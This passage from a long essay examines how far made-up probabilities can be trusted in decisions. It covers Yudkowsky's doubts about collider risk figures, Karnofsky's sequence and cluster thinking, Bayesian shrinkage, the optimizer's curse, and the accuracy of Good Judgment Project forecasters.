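This is more careful than the talk Yudkowsky described. It also answers part of his complaint about authority, because an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed can draw on some data. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. The safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, took about 30 steps to reach a bound of two in a billion per year. An error rate of just 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

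That analysis had a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to notice if the planet had been destroyed.

Biomedical retractions and hospital drug charts are an odd reference class for particle physics, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hard sciences may make fewer errors. But their figures are based on counts, which is what Yudkowsky asked for.

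There are no counts for the other term, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what value to give it. Their example suggests it could be tiny. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the earlier analysis, their new bound was one in a trillion per year, lower than the flawed one. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, and usually does. If the second term is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the speaker's one in a million becomes one in a trillion. So Yudkowsky was right about this term but not the other, and that is enough to make the product unreliable.

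He was less right that no paper could make a difference. Ord and colleagues agree that doubt never disappears, but point out that independent arguments shrink it. The black-hole study contains three arguments. Black holes this small should decay at once. If they didn't decay, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes, which matter can stop. And if they were both stable and neutral, any that could eat the Earth quickly would also have eaten white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. The real chance must be higher because the arguments share a good deal of physics, but a second or third argument clearly helps.

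Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that the speakers would have used the same argument with the same numbers whatever the physicists had published. The paper partly supports him. It praises the three-part argument, but then grants a figure of 1 in 10,000 for the sake of discussion, without calculating it from the three parts.

Ord and colleagues consider whether the same reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for that to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the same argument about the collider, whose discoveries might one day prevent a catastrophe. The argument is weaker there, because people had described specific ways for the collider to do harm, but nobody had described how it would save anyone.

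Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is mistaken and readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimated risk still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million. The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe, but this doesn't settle the argument, because that outcome would be almost certain even if the risk were one in a million.

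### An inconsistency Yudkowsky left alone

Yudkowsky admits that his attitudes don't fit together. A lottery machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him substantially more than the Large Hadron Collider does, which implies that he puts the collider's risk below one in a million. But he doesn't believe he could make a million statements as solid as "the Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which implies a risk above one in a million.

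A reader devised a thought experiment to show that these preferences are inconsistent. A machine picks at random from a million statements, all of which Yudkowsky holds as firmly as the one about the collider, and destroys the world if the one it picks is false. He expects more than one to be false, so he prefers the plain lottery to the machine. But he would rather rely on any single statement than on the lottery. If someone replaced the lottery with the statements one at a time, he would approve of all million changes, although together they produce the machine he wanted to avoid.

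He refused to remove the problem by adjusting one of the beliefs, which he compared to scribbling on one of two conflicting maps until they match. His refusal is sensible if he can't tell which belief is wrong, but it leaves open whether the collider should have worried him more. The example may also explain part of the difference. Another reader said that a lottery machine is frightening because somebody must have built a device that can destroy the world, and devices can switch on by accident.

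### Decisions that come before the numbers

Vaden Masrani, the machine-learning researcher who parodied Ord's use of expert opinion, makes a demand close to Yudkowsky's. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, he objects to probabilities that are not based on a dataset. He does not object to Bayesian statistics, his own research field.

His best-known argument uses the example of choosing a drink at breakfast. To choose by expected value, you list the options, such as coffee and tea, and their possible consequences, such as a burnt mouth or a late night. You give each consequence a probability for each drink, decide what kind of scale to measure value on, and place every consequence on it. Then you multiply, add and pick the drink with the highest total. Every step before the multiplication also involves a decision. If you used expected value to make those decisions too, each would need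 its own list of options and probabilities, and so on forever, so you have to start with some other method.

His correspondent Mauricio replied in *Human Decision Making* that people already have some beliefs and preferences they never had to choose, and can start from those. Masrani granted in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* that inherited starting beliefs would stop the regress. It is still true that calculating expected value can't be the whole of decision-making, but this is a weak objection to people like Alexander and Karnofsky, who never said it was.

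Masrani has a better point about options. When a friend asked him whether to quit a job, an expected value calculation would have compared quitting with staying, but Masrani asked about part-time work, a leave of absence, and whether something about the job could change. Mauricio's *Maximum Expected Utility as a Normative Ideal* replies that looking for more options is itself an option, often the one with the highest expected value. That is right in principle, but a person who has filled in a table for two choices may feel finished, and nothing in the table shows that the best choice is missing.

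Masrani also goes further than Yudkowsky. Borrowing from the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that human history depends on future knowledge, which nobody can predict today, so nobody can put a probability on humanity's future. Mauricio thought this conclusion didn't follow, and he was right. A cure for ageing is surely less likely by next year than by 2100, and that is a judgement of probability about a future discovery. Popper's critics can rebut the argument with that comparison alone, but justifying a figure such as "10%" takes more.

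Masrani also doesn't share Yudkowsky's belief that probability theory supplies the laws of good reasoning. Yudkowsky warns that breaking these laws leads to paradox. In *The Credence Assumption*, Masrani replies that the philosopher William MacAskill runs into many paradoxes by following them, such as a tiny probability of infinite value determining every decision.

### What textbook problems leave out

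A more practical criticism comes from inside effective altruism. In *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger titotal complains that the community's teaching on Bayes' rule tends to stop at puzzles like the mammogram problem, where every number is given, unlike in real questions. To estimate whether aliens exist, for example, someone might guess a 1% prior, guess that the many UFO reports are ten times as likely if they do, and arrive at about 9%. The arithmetic is correct, but both inputs are made up. The post calls this "pop-Bayes".

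The beginner's method of updating a single probability can fail even on a simple puzzle. Suppose a friend's coin, which may or may not be biased, lands heads three times in a row, and you want the chance of heads on the next toss. Starting from 50% and updating that figure doesn't work, because you would need to know how likely the first three heads were *given* that the fourth toss will be heads. The proper method gives a probability to every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, and updates all of them. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the answer is 80%.

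The answer depends heavily on that assumption. You would assume that a coin from somebody's pocket was almost certainly fair, and three heads would leave the answer near 50%. So better mathematics makes the assumption visible but doesn't determine what it should be. Titotal published the post as an abandoned draft, unsure of its conclusions, and accepts that people who guess this way and regularly check their results can forecast some near-term events very well.

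### What a stated number lets people dispute

Yudkowsky's readers objected at once. One argued that most reasoning about social questions doesn't begin with numbers, so his rule would forbid them almost everywhere. This reader preferred to make up a figure, then revise it at the slightest evidence that it conflicted with the others, and saw the biggest problem as *anchoring*, the influence of a number seen earlier on a later estimate. Someone else replied that if anchoring is that strong, it is a reason not to make up the figure at all.

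Another defence is that a claim of 1 in 1,000 gives people something to argue with, unlike "there's a chance". In the collider thread, one reader thought the speaker's first figure was too low, since physicists already know that their theories conflict with each other. The reader thought the second was much too high, since very few errors would be of exactly the kind that destroys the Earth. The reader could not have made these objections to "the papers might be wrong, and who knows what happens then". The same reader found Yudkowsky's 75% useful because his prose had made him seem more certain than that.

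Splitting a fear into parts and multiplying their probabilities can also correct it. Another reader suspected that people feared the collider more than the product of their two separate doubts would justify, and trusted the product more. With many parts, multiplying can instead make the estimate too low, an error Yudkowsky later named the multiple-stage fallacy.

Officials often have to decide without good data. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers routinely derive rough and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and according to the essay they have no alternative, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for a dataset, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, who was willing to decide about the collider and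 wanted to do it by arguing over a rule.

### Where Yudkowsky and Alexander disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between Alexander and Yudkowsky comes from their examples. Alexander (2013), in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, uses a problem on which intuition is very poor and researchers have measured everything except the one figure the doctor forgot. Yudkowsky uses a fielder whose intuition is excellent, and then a collider for which nobody had measured the most important figure. Alexander requires a guess to be within a factor of ten, which rules out the collider calculation. Yudkowsky objects to giving guesses borrowed authority, and Alexander likewise warns the doctor not to present her guess to a patient as established.

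Yudkowsky and Alexander disagree about questions like whether there will be a war next year, where there is little data and nobody has tested the intuition. Yudkowsky would leave the feeling vague and write "probably", because he thought that putting "70%" in his posts would look silly and make him reason worse. Alexander would write "70%", and on Astral Codex Ten he defends such figures as a convenient way to talk.

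Yudkowsky's objection is factual: people's brains are not calibrated well enough for the figure to be accurate. Alexander's yearly scorecards are a suitable test of this for claims of 70%, but they are little use for claims of one in a thousand. Even if he made a hundred predictions a year, all at those odds, he should expect to get only about one wrong in ten years.

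## Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Alexander's advice about Pascal's Mugging was to do the calculation and take it into account, which leaves open how much weight to give it. Karnofsky gave a fuller answer in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay on GiveWell's blog. He would do the calculation, even with guessed numbers, but limit how much an uncertain result can affect the decision, however large that result is.

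*Sequence thinking*, in his terms, means deciding with a single model of the world. You break the decision into questions, give your best guess on each, and accept whatever follows from the guesses. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the decision from several perspectives, noting which choice each one supports, and giving more weight to the perspectives you trust more. A perspective might be a detailed calculation or something as crude as "plans like this usually go badly".

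### Vaccines or space colonies

Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research to improve the odds that people eventually colonise space.

The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar, then applies discounts. They cut the vaccine estimate by 50% because the costs may be understated and the evidence overstated, and by another 50% for doubts about the organisation's competence. They cut the space estimate by 95% because it is so speculative, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccines, and 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better track record. The space charity still has the higher estimate, so the sequence thinker picks it.

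Karnofsky uses letters for the underlying quantities, so the figures here are invented. The discounts leave a quarter of the vaccine estimate and one part in 8,000 of the space estimate. Suppose vaccines first seemed to save a life for $5,000, which the discounts raise to $20,000. Suppose also that the space charity spends $1 million a year and raises the odds of colonisation by one in a million, and that colonisation is worth a trillion lives. That is $1 per life, which the discounts raise to $8,000. A further discount of 90% would raise it to $80,000 and put the space charity behind, but valuing colonisation at a quadrillion lives instead of a trillion would then bring it down to $80. The choice between a trillion and a quadrillion is a pure guess, and it affects the comparison more than everything known about the two organisations.

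The cluster thinker looks at the same facts and chooses the vaccines. The vaccine calculation gives a strikingly good result and probably isn't badly wrong, which is a major point in the vaccines' favour. The space calculation also gives a good result, but it is too uncertain to deserve much weight. Space still comes out ahead after the discounts, but that counts as only one point in its favour. The cluster thinker is also fairly confident that the vaccine charity is better run, that experts prefer it, and that charities like it have a better record.

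Both people calculated expected values, but they handle doubt differently. The sequence thinker discounts the estimate for doubt, and a large enough estimate can always outweigh the discount. The cluster thinker limits how much weight a doubtful argument can have, which Karnofsky calls "sandboxing". Under this limit, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

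### Robustness and regression to normality

The limit depends on *robustness*, meaning how little a conclusion would be likely to change with more information or a better model. Karnofsky admits he hasn't defined it precisely. He illustrates it in a technical supplement, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), with two bets that each pay $100, one if a fair coin lands heads and the other if a business he knows little about goes public. His best guess for the business is 60%, which he lowers to 50% to be conservative, so both bets have an expected value of $50.

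Suppose only a third of his past investments have paid off. This record barely affects his estimate for the coin, because he knows how coins work, but it gives him a reason to distrust his estimate for the business. He might therefore accept the coin bet and refuse the business investment at the same price.

Cluster thinkers also tend to apply what Karnofsky calls *regression to normality*. The stranger an action is, the more robust the argument for it has to be before they take it. In effect, one of the perspectives they weigh is that what seems normal is usually right.

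Karnofsky's best illustration is a drunk man who has reasoned that jumping from a height has a high expected value. The man could discount his estimate for drunkenness, but he would have to choose the discount while drunk. A flat rule against doing anything unusual while drunk is much safer. Karnofsky thinks a milder version of this problem applies to nearly everyone considering a strange and consequential action, since people easily overestimate how rational they are compared with others. He also thinks that the worse the means an argument would justify, the more robust the argument should be, and he cites violent fanatics who let one overriding goal excuse everything.

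He concedes that this can make people conform to terrible beliefs. In a society that keeps slaves, for example, it could lead people to dismiss the argument for abolition because it seems strange to them.

### Why hold a calculation back

Karnofsky's standard example of sequence thinking is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for *cryonics*, the freezing of a body or head after death in the hope of reviving the person later. Karnofsky reports that Hanson lists ten propositions that together imply he should sign up, and gives each a probability between 50% and 80%. Multiplying ten probabilities of 80% gives about 11%, and multiplying ten of 50% gives about 0.1%.

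So the result varies by a factor of 110 even if every guess falls inside Hanson's range, and by much more if one guess falls outside it. If nine steps each have an 80% chance and one has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance of success is about 1 in 750,000. Forgetting a step that unlikely changes the result by about as much.

People who make such lists know some of the dangers. In *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011), Jeff Kaufman made each guess assuming that all the earlier steps had gone well, because the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of a cryonics company are hardly independent. Guesses made this way can legitimately be multiplied, but the method can't reveal a step that nobody thought of.

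A chain of probabilities can also fail at a step its maker hardly discussed. An economist recalled on Econlib that when Hanson explained his cryonics formula, he spent almost all his time on scientific progress. Another Econlib discussion argues that Hanson is right to sign up if cryonics gives him a 5% chance of ten more healthy years, but that it is an undue burden on his family if it gives a 5% chance of a computer simulation of him and a one in a million chance of reviving the man himself. Hanson could be right about all the science and still overestimate his chance of survival by a factor of 50,000 if a simulation of him would not be him.

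Karnofsky thinks such errors mostly make unusual plans look better than they are. He is right when the estimate is based on a list of things that must all go well, since adding a forgotten requirement can only lower the estimate. But a list can also leave out other routes to the same outcome, which makes the estimate too low. Critics of step-by-step estimates of AI catastrophe often point this out.

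Karnofsky also argues that successful forecasters work more like cluster thinkers. The election forecaster Nate Silver has written that he worries whenever his forecasts differ radically from his competitors', and that group forecasts tend to beat individual ones. Karnofsky adds that in a forecasting system built from several models, a component whose output differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion would probably contain a coding error.

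The success of combined forecasts supports less than he wants it to. It is a good reason to consult several models, but the cap needs some other justification. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*, objected that forecasters combine predictions, while cluster thinkers combine decisions. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so one forecaster out of ten can move the average by at most ten percentage points. Expected values have no such limit. If nine models value a donation at one life and a tenth values it at ten billion, the average is about a billion lives, almost all of it from the tenth model.

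Part of that justification may be that our calculations leave out so much. Karnofsky expects most of the good a donation does to come from effects nobody listed. A model that covers only the listed effects is then weak evidence about the total, and he thinks rough guides such as expert opinion and ordinary morality often predict the rest better. He gives no data for this. The claim is plausible for expert opinion, since experts have usually heard objections that a newcomer hasn't, but it is harder to judge for ordinary morality.

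### Beers, restaurants and shrinking estimates

Karnofsky had tried to justify the same caution mathematically three years earlier, in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He started with restaurants. Most people would trust a place with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over a place with three reviews averaging 5, even though 5 is the higher estimate. The site BeerAdvocate handled this by giving every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's overall average of 3.66:

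score = (number of reviews × the beer's average + 10 × 3.66) / (number of reviews + 10)

A beer with three five-star reviews scores only 3.97, while one with a hundred scores 4.88, because the score stays closer to the average when there is less evidence.

An estimate of a charity's value doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of its error instead. Dario Amodei, who did the mathematics for him, assumed that both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The *standard deviation* measures the spread of such a curve, with about two-thirds of cases within one standard deviation of the middle, and the *variance* is its square. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the prior and the estimate, with each weighted by one divided by its variance:

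adjusted value = (prior / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

Karnofsky's charts use a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, meaning that most actions do between −1 and +1 units of good. The formula then reduces to the estimate divided by (1 + error²). Here is what happens to an estimate of 10:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
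|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

So the last estimate, which could easily be off by its own full size, ends up having almost no effect.

He applies this to Pascal's Mugging. If the mugger's offer seems to be worth X, and the error in that estimate is also about X because the claim has no support, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This value falls as the promise grows, from 0.5 for a claim of 1 to about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about a millionth for a claim of a million. Someone who instead gave the claim of a million a 99.99% chance of being nonsense would feel very cautious but would still value it at 100.

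This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the error grows along with the claim. If the error stayed at 10, a claim of ten million would shrink only to about 99,000, which is still enormous. The second is that the prior is a bell curve. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives a chance of less than one in 10²³ that a given action is worth more than 10, so anybody who adopts it has all but ruled out an extraordinary opportunity before hearing the argument for it. That may be right about muggers, but it is a far more extreme probability than most people would dare to make up, and it is easy to accept without noticing because the shape of the curve implies it and nobody has to state it.

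Ord objected on these lines in the comments on GiveWell's post. He accepted shrinkage in general, writing that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next because the average is 100. But he thought a normal distribution was wrong for both Pascal's Mugging and the safety reports he and his colleagues had analysed. Karnofsky had singled out a passage in which they allowed a 90% chance that their own argument was flawed and found that the argument still mattered a great deal. He saw this allowance as another ad hoc discount of the kind that is never big enough.

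Ord has the stronger argument about the collider. The typical value of a person's past actions is a reasonable starting point for judging a mugger, but a poor guide to whether a new machine can destroy the Earth.

### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage matters even more when someone picks the best of many options. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its estimate happened to be favourable.

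In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. If the true values are one unit apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its value falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in their simulation.

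The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse produces an over-optimistic estimate but not necessarily a bad decision. If all the options are equally uncertain, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, though the chooser should expect less from it than the estimate suggests.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate works worse when some options are much more uncertain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a charity evaluator with 30 options. Their true effects averaged zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. With errors of 50 for every option, the top estimate was typically about 25% too high. Then titotal made 15 of the options "speculative", with errors of 200 but no better on average. A speculative option had the top estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually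 the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative options saved almost twice as many lives.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is the same shrinkage that Karnofsky used. With a prior of zero, each estimate is multiplied by

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true effects)²)

The correction factor is 0.8 for grounded options and 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative option has to look four times as good as a grounded one to tie. With this correction, titotal's evaluator picked a grounded option about 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two kinds about 75% of the time.

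This is close to the choice between vaccines and space colonisation, and it supports Karnofsky's suspicion of the larger number. It doesn't settle that choice, because titotal gave both kinds of option the same spread of true effects. If the true effects of speculative causes were spread four times as widely, with a standard deviation of 400, their factor would be 0.8 again and they would need no special penalty. People who favour speculative causes tend to believe in something like this wider spread, with most projects achieving nothing and a few achieving an immense amount. Titotal points out that evaluators see only the estimates, which mix real differences with errors. Good data could separate the two, but where such data exist, the uncertainty is usually small anyway.

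GiveWell mostly corrects the inputs instead. For example, it multiplies the income gains found in a disputed deworming study by 0.13. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), GiveWell wrote that such sceptical adjustments mostly deal with the optimiser's curse, though not always. Titotal isn't fully persuaded, because adjusting each programme separately ignores that GiveWell then picks the programmes with the highest estimates. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* applies shrinkage to GiveWell's top charities and finds that one, New Incentives, might deserve less money, though it uses bell curves mainly for mathematical convenience.

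The optimizer's curse can also affect people who don't use numbers. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* (2019) describes a donor who compares charities only by how he feels about them, and notes that this process also combines uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option. Someone who ranks ten causes by gut feeling will also tend to pick one they overrate. Cluster thinkers face the same problem, although the cap prevents a single large error from determining the result.

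### The case for sequence thinking

Karnofsky writes in his essay that the world needs more sequence thinking, and needs it more than it needs more cluster thinking. He feels that effective altruists often regress too little towards normality, but that most other people regress far too much.

Sequence thinking lets other people inspect the reasoning. If someone says "this leads to A, which leads to B" and is wrong about B, somebody else can point out the mistake. Karnofsky finds his own outside views (judgements from track records and general patterns) very hard to explain, because many of them rest partly on personal experiences that are difficult to examine and even harder to share. He says that people who favour sequence thinking have often pushed him to spell out his views, and that he has rarely regretted doing so. He thinks GiveWell's cost-effectiveness figures have probably done more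 good by making its staff argue about their assumptions than by ranking the top charities.

He also values sequence thinking as a source of new ideas. An argument that defers to expert opinion and custom at every step will seldom reach a new conclusion. With sequence thinking, people can set those aside and see where the reasoning leads, and he believes many scientific breakthroughs came about this way. Much of the expert opinion that cluster thinkers rely on also comes from experts following chains of reasoning.

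In Karnofsky's experience, people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it more deeply than cluster thinkers, who often hold sensible beliefs from the start but improve less with study. Someone who understands what makes projects succeed or fail can make a prediction even about a project with no close precedent, where knowing only that "projects like this tend to fail" doesn't help.

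Putting everything in one unit also guards against scope insensitivity, the error in the experiment about saving birds. He is less sure that sequence thinking protects against bias in general. When the important inputs are guesses, he says, it often seems possible to reach whatever conclusion you want. Trusting your intuition about the value of colonising space isn't obviously better than trusting your intuition about which charity to fund.

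His compromise is to explore with sequence thinking and decide with cluster thinking. If a chain of reasoning becomes robust enough, as in much of engineering, the two styles give the same answer. He makes an exception for promising but probably flawed ideas, which can be worth backing if that gets people to test and improve them and doesn't displace better options. GiveWell itself was an example. Its early estimates of the cost of saving a life were too optimistic, and donors who followed its recommendations did less good directly than the estimates implied, but they helped the organisation grow into a better one.

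### When the cap gives the wrong answer

Robert Wiblin put the most awkward case to Karnofsky in the comments. In his example, people believe the solar system is all there is. A charity that promotes space colonisation scores five out of five for potential impact, but loses overall to a charity that helps people on Earth. Astronomers then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The potential impact is now 10²² times larger, but the score can't rise above five, so the decision stays the same.

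Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical decision but can make the average result worse, because it fails in the cases where the most is at stake. Karnofsky denied this, and said that ignoring the discovery of a bigger universe could be perfectly rational. He has a point, because the discovery doesn't show that the charity can get anyone there. But a donor who rejected the charity because the solar system seemed too small to be worth the trouble, rather than because the charity seemed unlikely to succeed, should reconsider. A score already at its maximum can't rise to show this.

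Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at GiveWell, worried about counting points without weighing their importance. He thought a possible nuclear meltdown should outweigh even certain rudeness or a breach of company policy. He also thought a transparent, well-run opera charity with room for more funding shouldn't beat an average vaccination charity just because it scores well on more criteria.

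Karnofsky answered that an argument's certainty sets only the *maximum* weight it can have. A very uncertain argument can count for a little, a moderately certain one for a lot, and a highly certain one can decide everything if the stakes are large enough. This resolves the opera example, because there is little doubt that vaccines do more good. It helps less with the meltdown example, where the answer depends on whether "I can imagine how this might cause a meltdown" counts as moderately or extremely uncertain. The essay gives no procedure for deciding that.

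A better calculation sometimes removes the problem. Carl Shulman argued in the same thread that enormous gaps between causes often come from considering the best case for one but not the other. A donor who counts effects on future generations for space research should count them for vaccines too, since vaccinated children also help shape the future. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gap but doubted it would be enough, because those effects are also guesses.

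Someone still has to set the weights. In the mathematical version, the result depends heavily on the prior. David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's 2011 post, took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved and assumed that it described one of the best 5% of charities. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Barry thought that GiveWell and the rival group Giving What We Can disagreed mainly about this spread, which neither had measured. BeerAdvocate faced a smaller version of the problem. Karnofsky believed that the site had once added more than ten average reviews to each beer, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

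In the informal version, others can't check the weights because they exist only in someone's head. Helen Toner asked how to tell a cluster thinker from someone who is rationalising, producing a new argument whenever the last one fails. Karnofsky replied that it is often hard and that he makes mistakes in both directions. Beckstead was at least as concerned about his own rationalising, since a person with ten arguments can lose one and comfortably fall back on the other nine. He advised re-examining the other nine when that happens.

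Karnofsky's own record shows both the risk and how to reduce it. He says he at first resisted arguments that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, arguments about the potential gains from letting workers migrate, and the views of effective altruists focused on the long-term future on which global catastrophic risks are most worrying. They looked to him like naive chains of logic. Later he found that people had researched them much more thoroughly than he had thought, and he now regards them as extremely important. Each time, he had misjudged how robust the argument was. He changed his mind because he kept looking into arguments he had given little weight. A person who uses the cap as a reason to stop looking won't discover such mistakes.

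### Bayesian shrinkage under another name

Several readers thought Karnofsky did not object to expected value itself. Ord wrote that people should maximise expected value but calculate it correctly, which includes adjusting for the prior. On this reading, cluster thinking is an intuitive way of shrinking estimates toward the prior.

Amodei took a view between the two. He thought expected value could be the right goal in principle but a poor working method, because the explicit calculations are usually too hard to get right. He compared this to physics, where every object consists of particles but hardly anybody analyses a bridge particle by particle. Similarly, Karnofsky wrote in his supplement that if someone offered him Apple shares at half the market price, he would know at once that he should buy, even though he couldn't give a sensible probability for any particular future price.

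Karnofsky's attempt to turn cluster thinking into a formula shows why he didn't rely on one. The formula weights each model's estimate by one over its variance. Beckstead tried it on two models, one valuing an action at 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and the other valuing it at 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The result is about 1,089, even though both models are confident and they contradict each other. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, said that in such a case the truth probably isn't somewhere between them, and that one of the models is badly wrong. The sensible response is to find out which. Karnofsky warned from the start that his framework might be badly flawed. He later added that its worked example used medians, although expected value is an average, because the averages came out unrealistically high. One model in that example has a median of about 22,500 and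 an average of about 156 billion.

Shrinkage and capping can also lead to different choices. One reader of *The best cause will disappoint you* remarked that once the estimates have been shrunk, a person who maximises expected value takes the highest, however uncertain it still is. A cluster thinker might choose differently. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, wrote there that the optimizer's curse is one of many reasons he still finds *worldview diversification* attractive, which means dividing money between causes that look best under different assumptions instead of giving it all to the one that currently looks best.

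The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* still gives Karnofsky's definitions, but people now use the terms more loosely. In one later exchange, sequence thinking meant dismissing a policy win as worthless unless a second, harder win followed, and cluster thinking meant supporting the policy because it might matter in some other way. Somebody objected that a sequence thinker can add that possibility to the model. The objection is correct, because omitting the possibility is a flaw in the model, whereas Karnofsky's distinction was about how to weigh a model's answer.

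## Are guessed probabilities accurate?

Yudkowsky doubted that a figure like "70%" could be accurate when it came from a feeling, while Alexander cited the records of practised forecasters. Most of those records come from tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

### The Good Judgment Project

Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions. More than 2,200 volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree began the first year. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Forecasters gave a probability from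 0% to 100% and could revise it until the question closed. They could use any method they liked, but for many questions they had little to calculate with.

The project assigned people at random to work alone or in teams, and to receive training or none. The training took about 45 minutes and covered reference classes, averaging several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence. At the end of the first year the project took the top 2% of forecasters, called them *superforecasters*, and put them in teams together. These are average scores from the second year, on Brier's doubled scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

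| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week a question was open, sometimes months before it closed, untrained people working alone did only slightly better than 0.50, the score for answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. The superforecasters did far better, and this was in a later year than the one that earned them the title. If luck had put them at the top, they should have fallen back towards the average. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

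Calibration was good overall, though everybody was somewhat overconfident. The worst errors came from people who said 100%. They were right only about 70% of the time when they said it early in a question, and about 90% of the time near the end. Combining many people's forecasts improved accuracy further. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts.

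Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tracked the training over all four years and found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that teams did about 10% better than people working alone. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which used more than 150,000 forecasts, found that better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics.

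The benefits of training and teams are now in dispute. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and when, so a person could look skilful by picking easy questions and waiting until the answer was nearly known. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025), Hauenstein and colleagues used a statistical model to separate ability from these choices, and found that the benefits mostly shrank or disappeared, and some reversed. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that knowing what to answer and when is part of the skill, and proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions at the same time.

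The original study had some safeguards. It compared scores within each question, which accounts for differences in difficulty, and the benefits of training held up after a check on when people first forecast and how often they revised. But the freedom to skip questions matters more to the dispute over made-up numbers than the value of 45 minutes' training does. A forecaster's record covers the questions they thought worth answering, so it is weaker evidence of how accurate they would be on a question they would have skipped.

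Even a good method can do badly on one question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, which was how often this usually happened in a period that long, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, about what a steady forecast of 15% would have scored, and untrained people working alone did slightly better.

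### Rounding the forecasts

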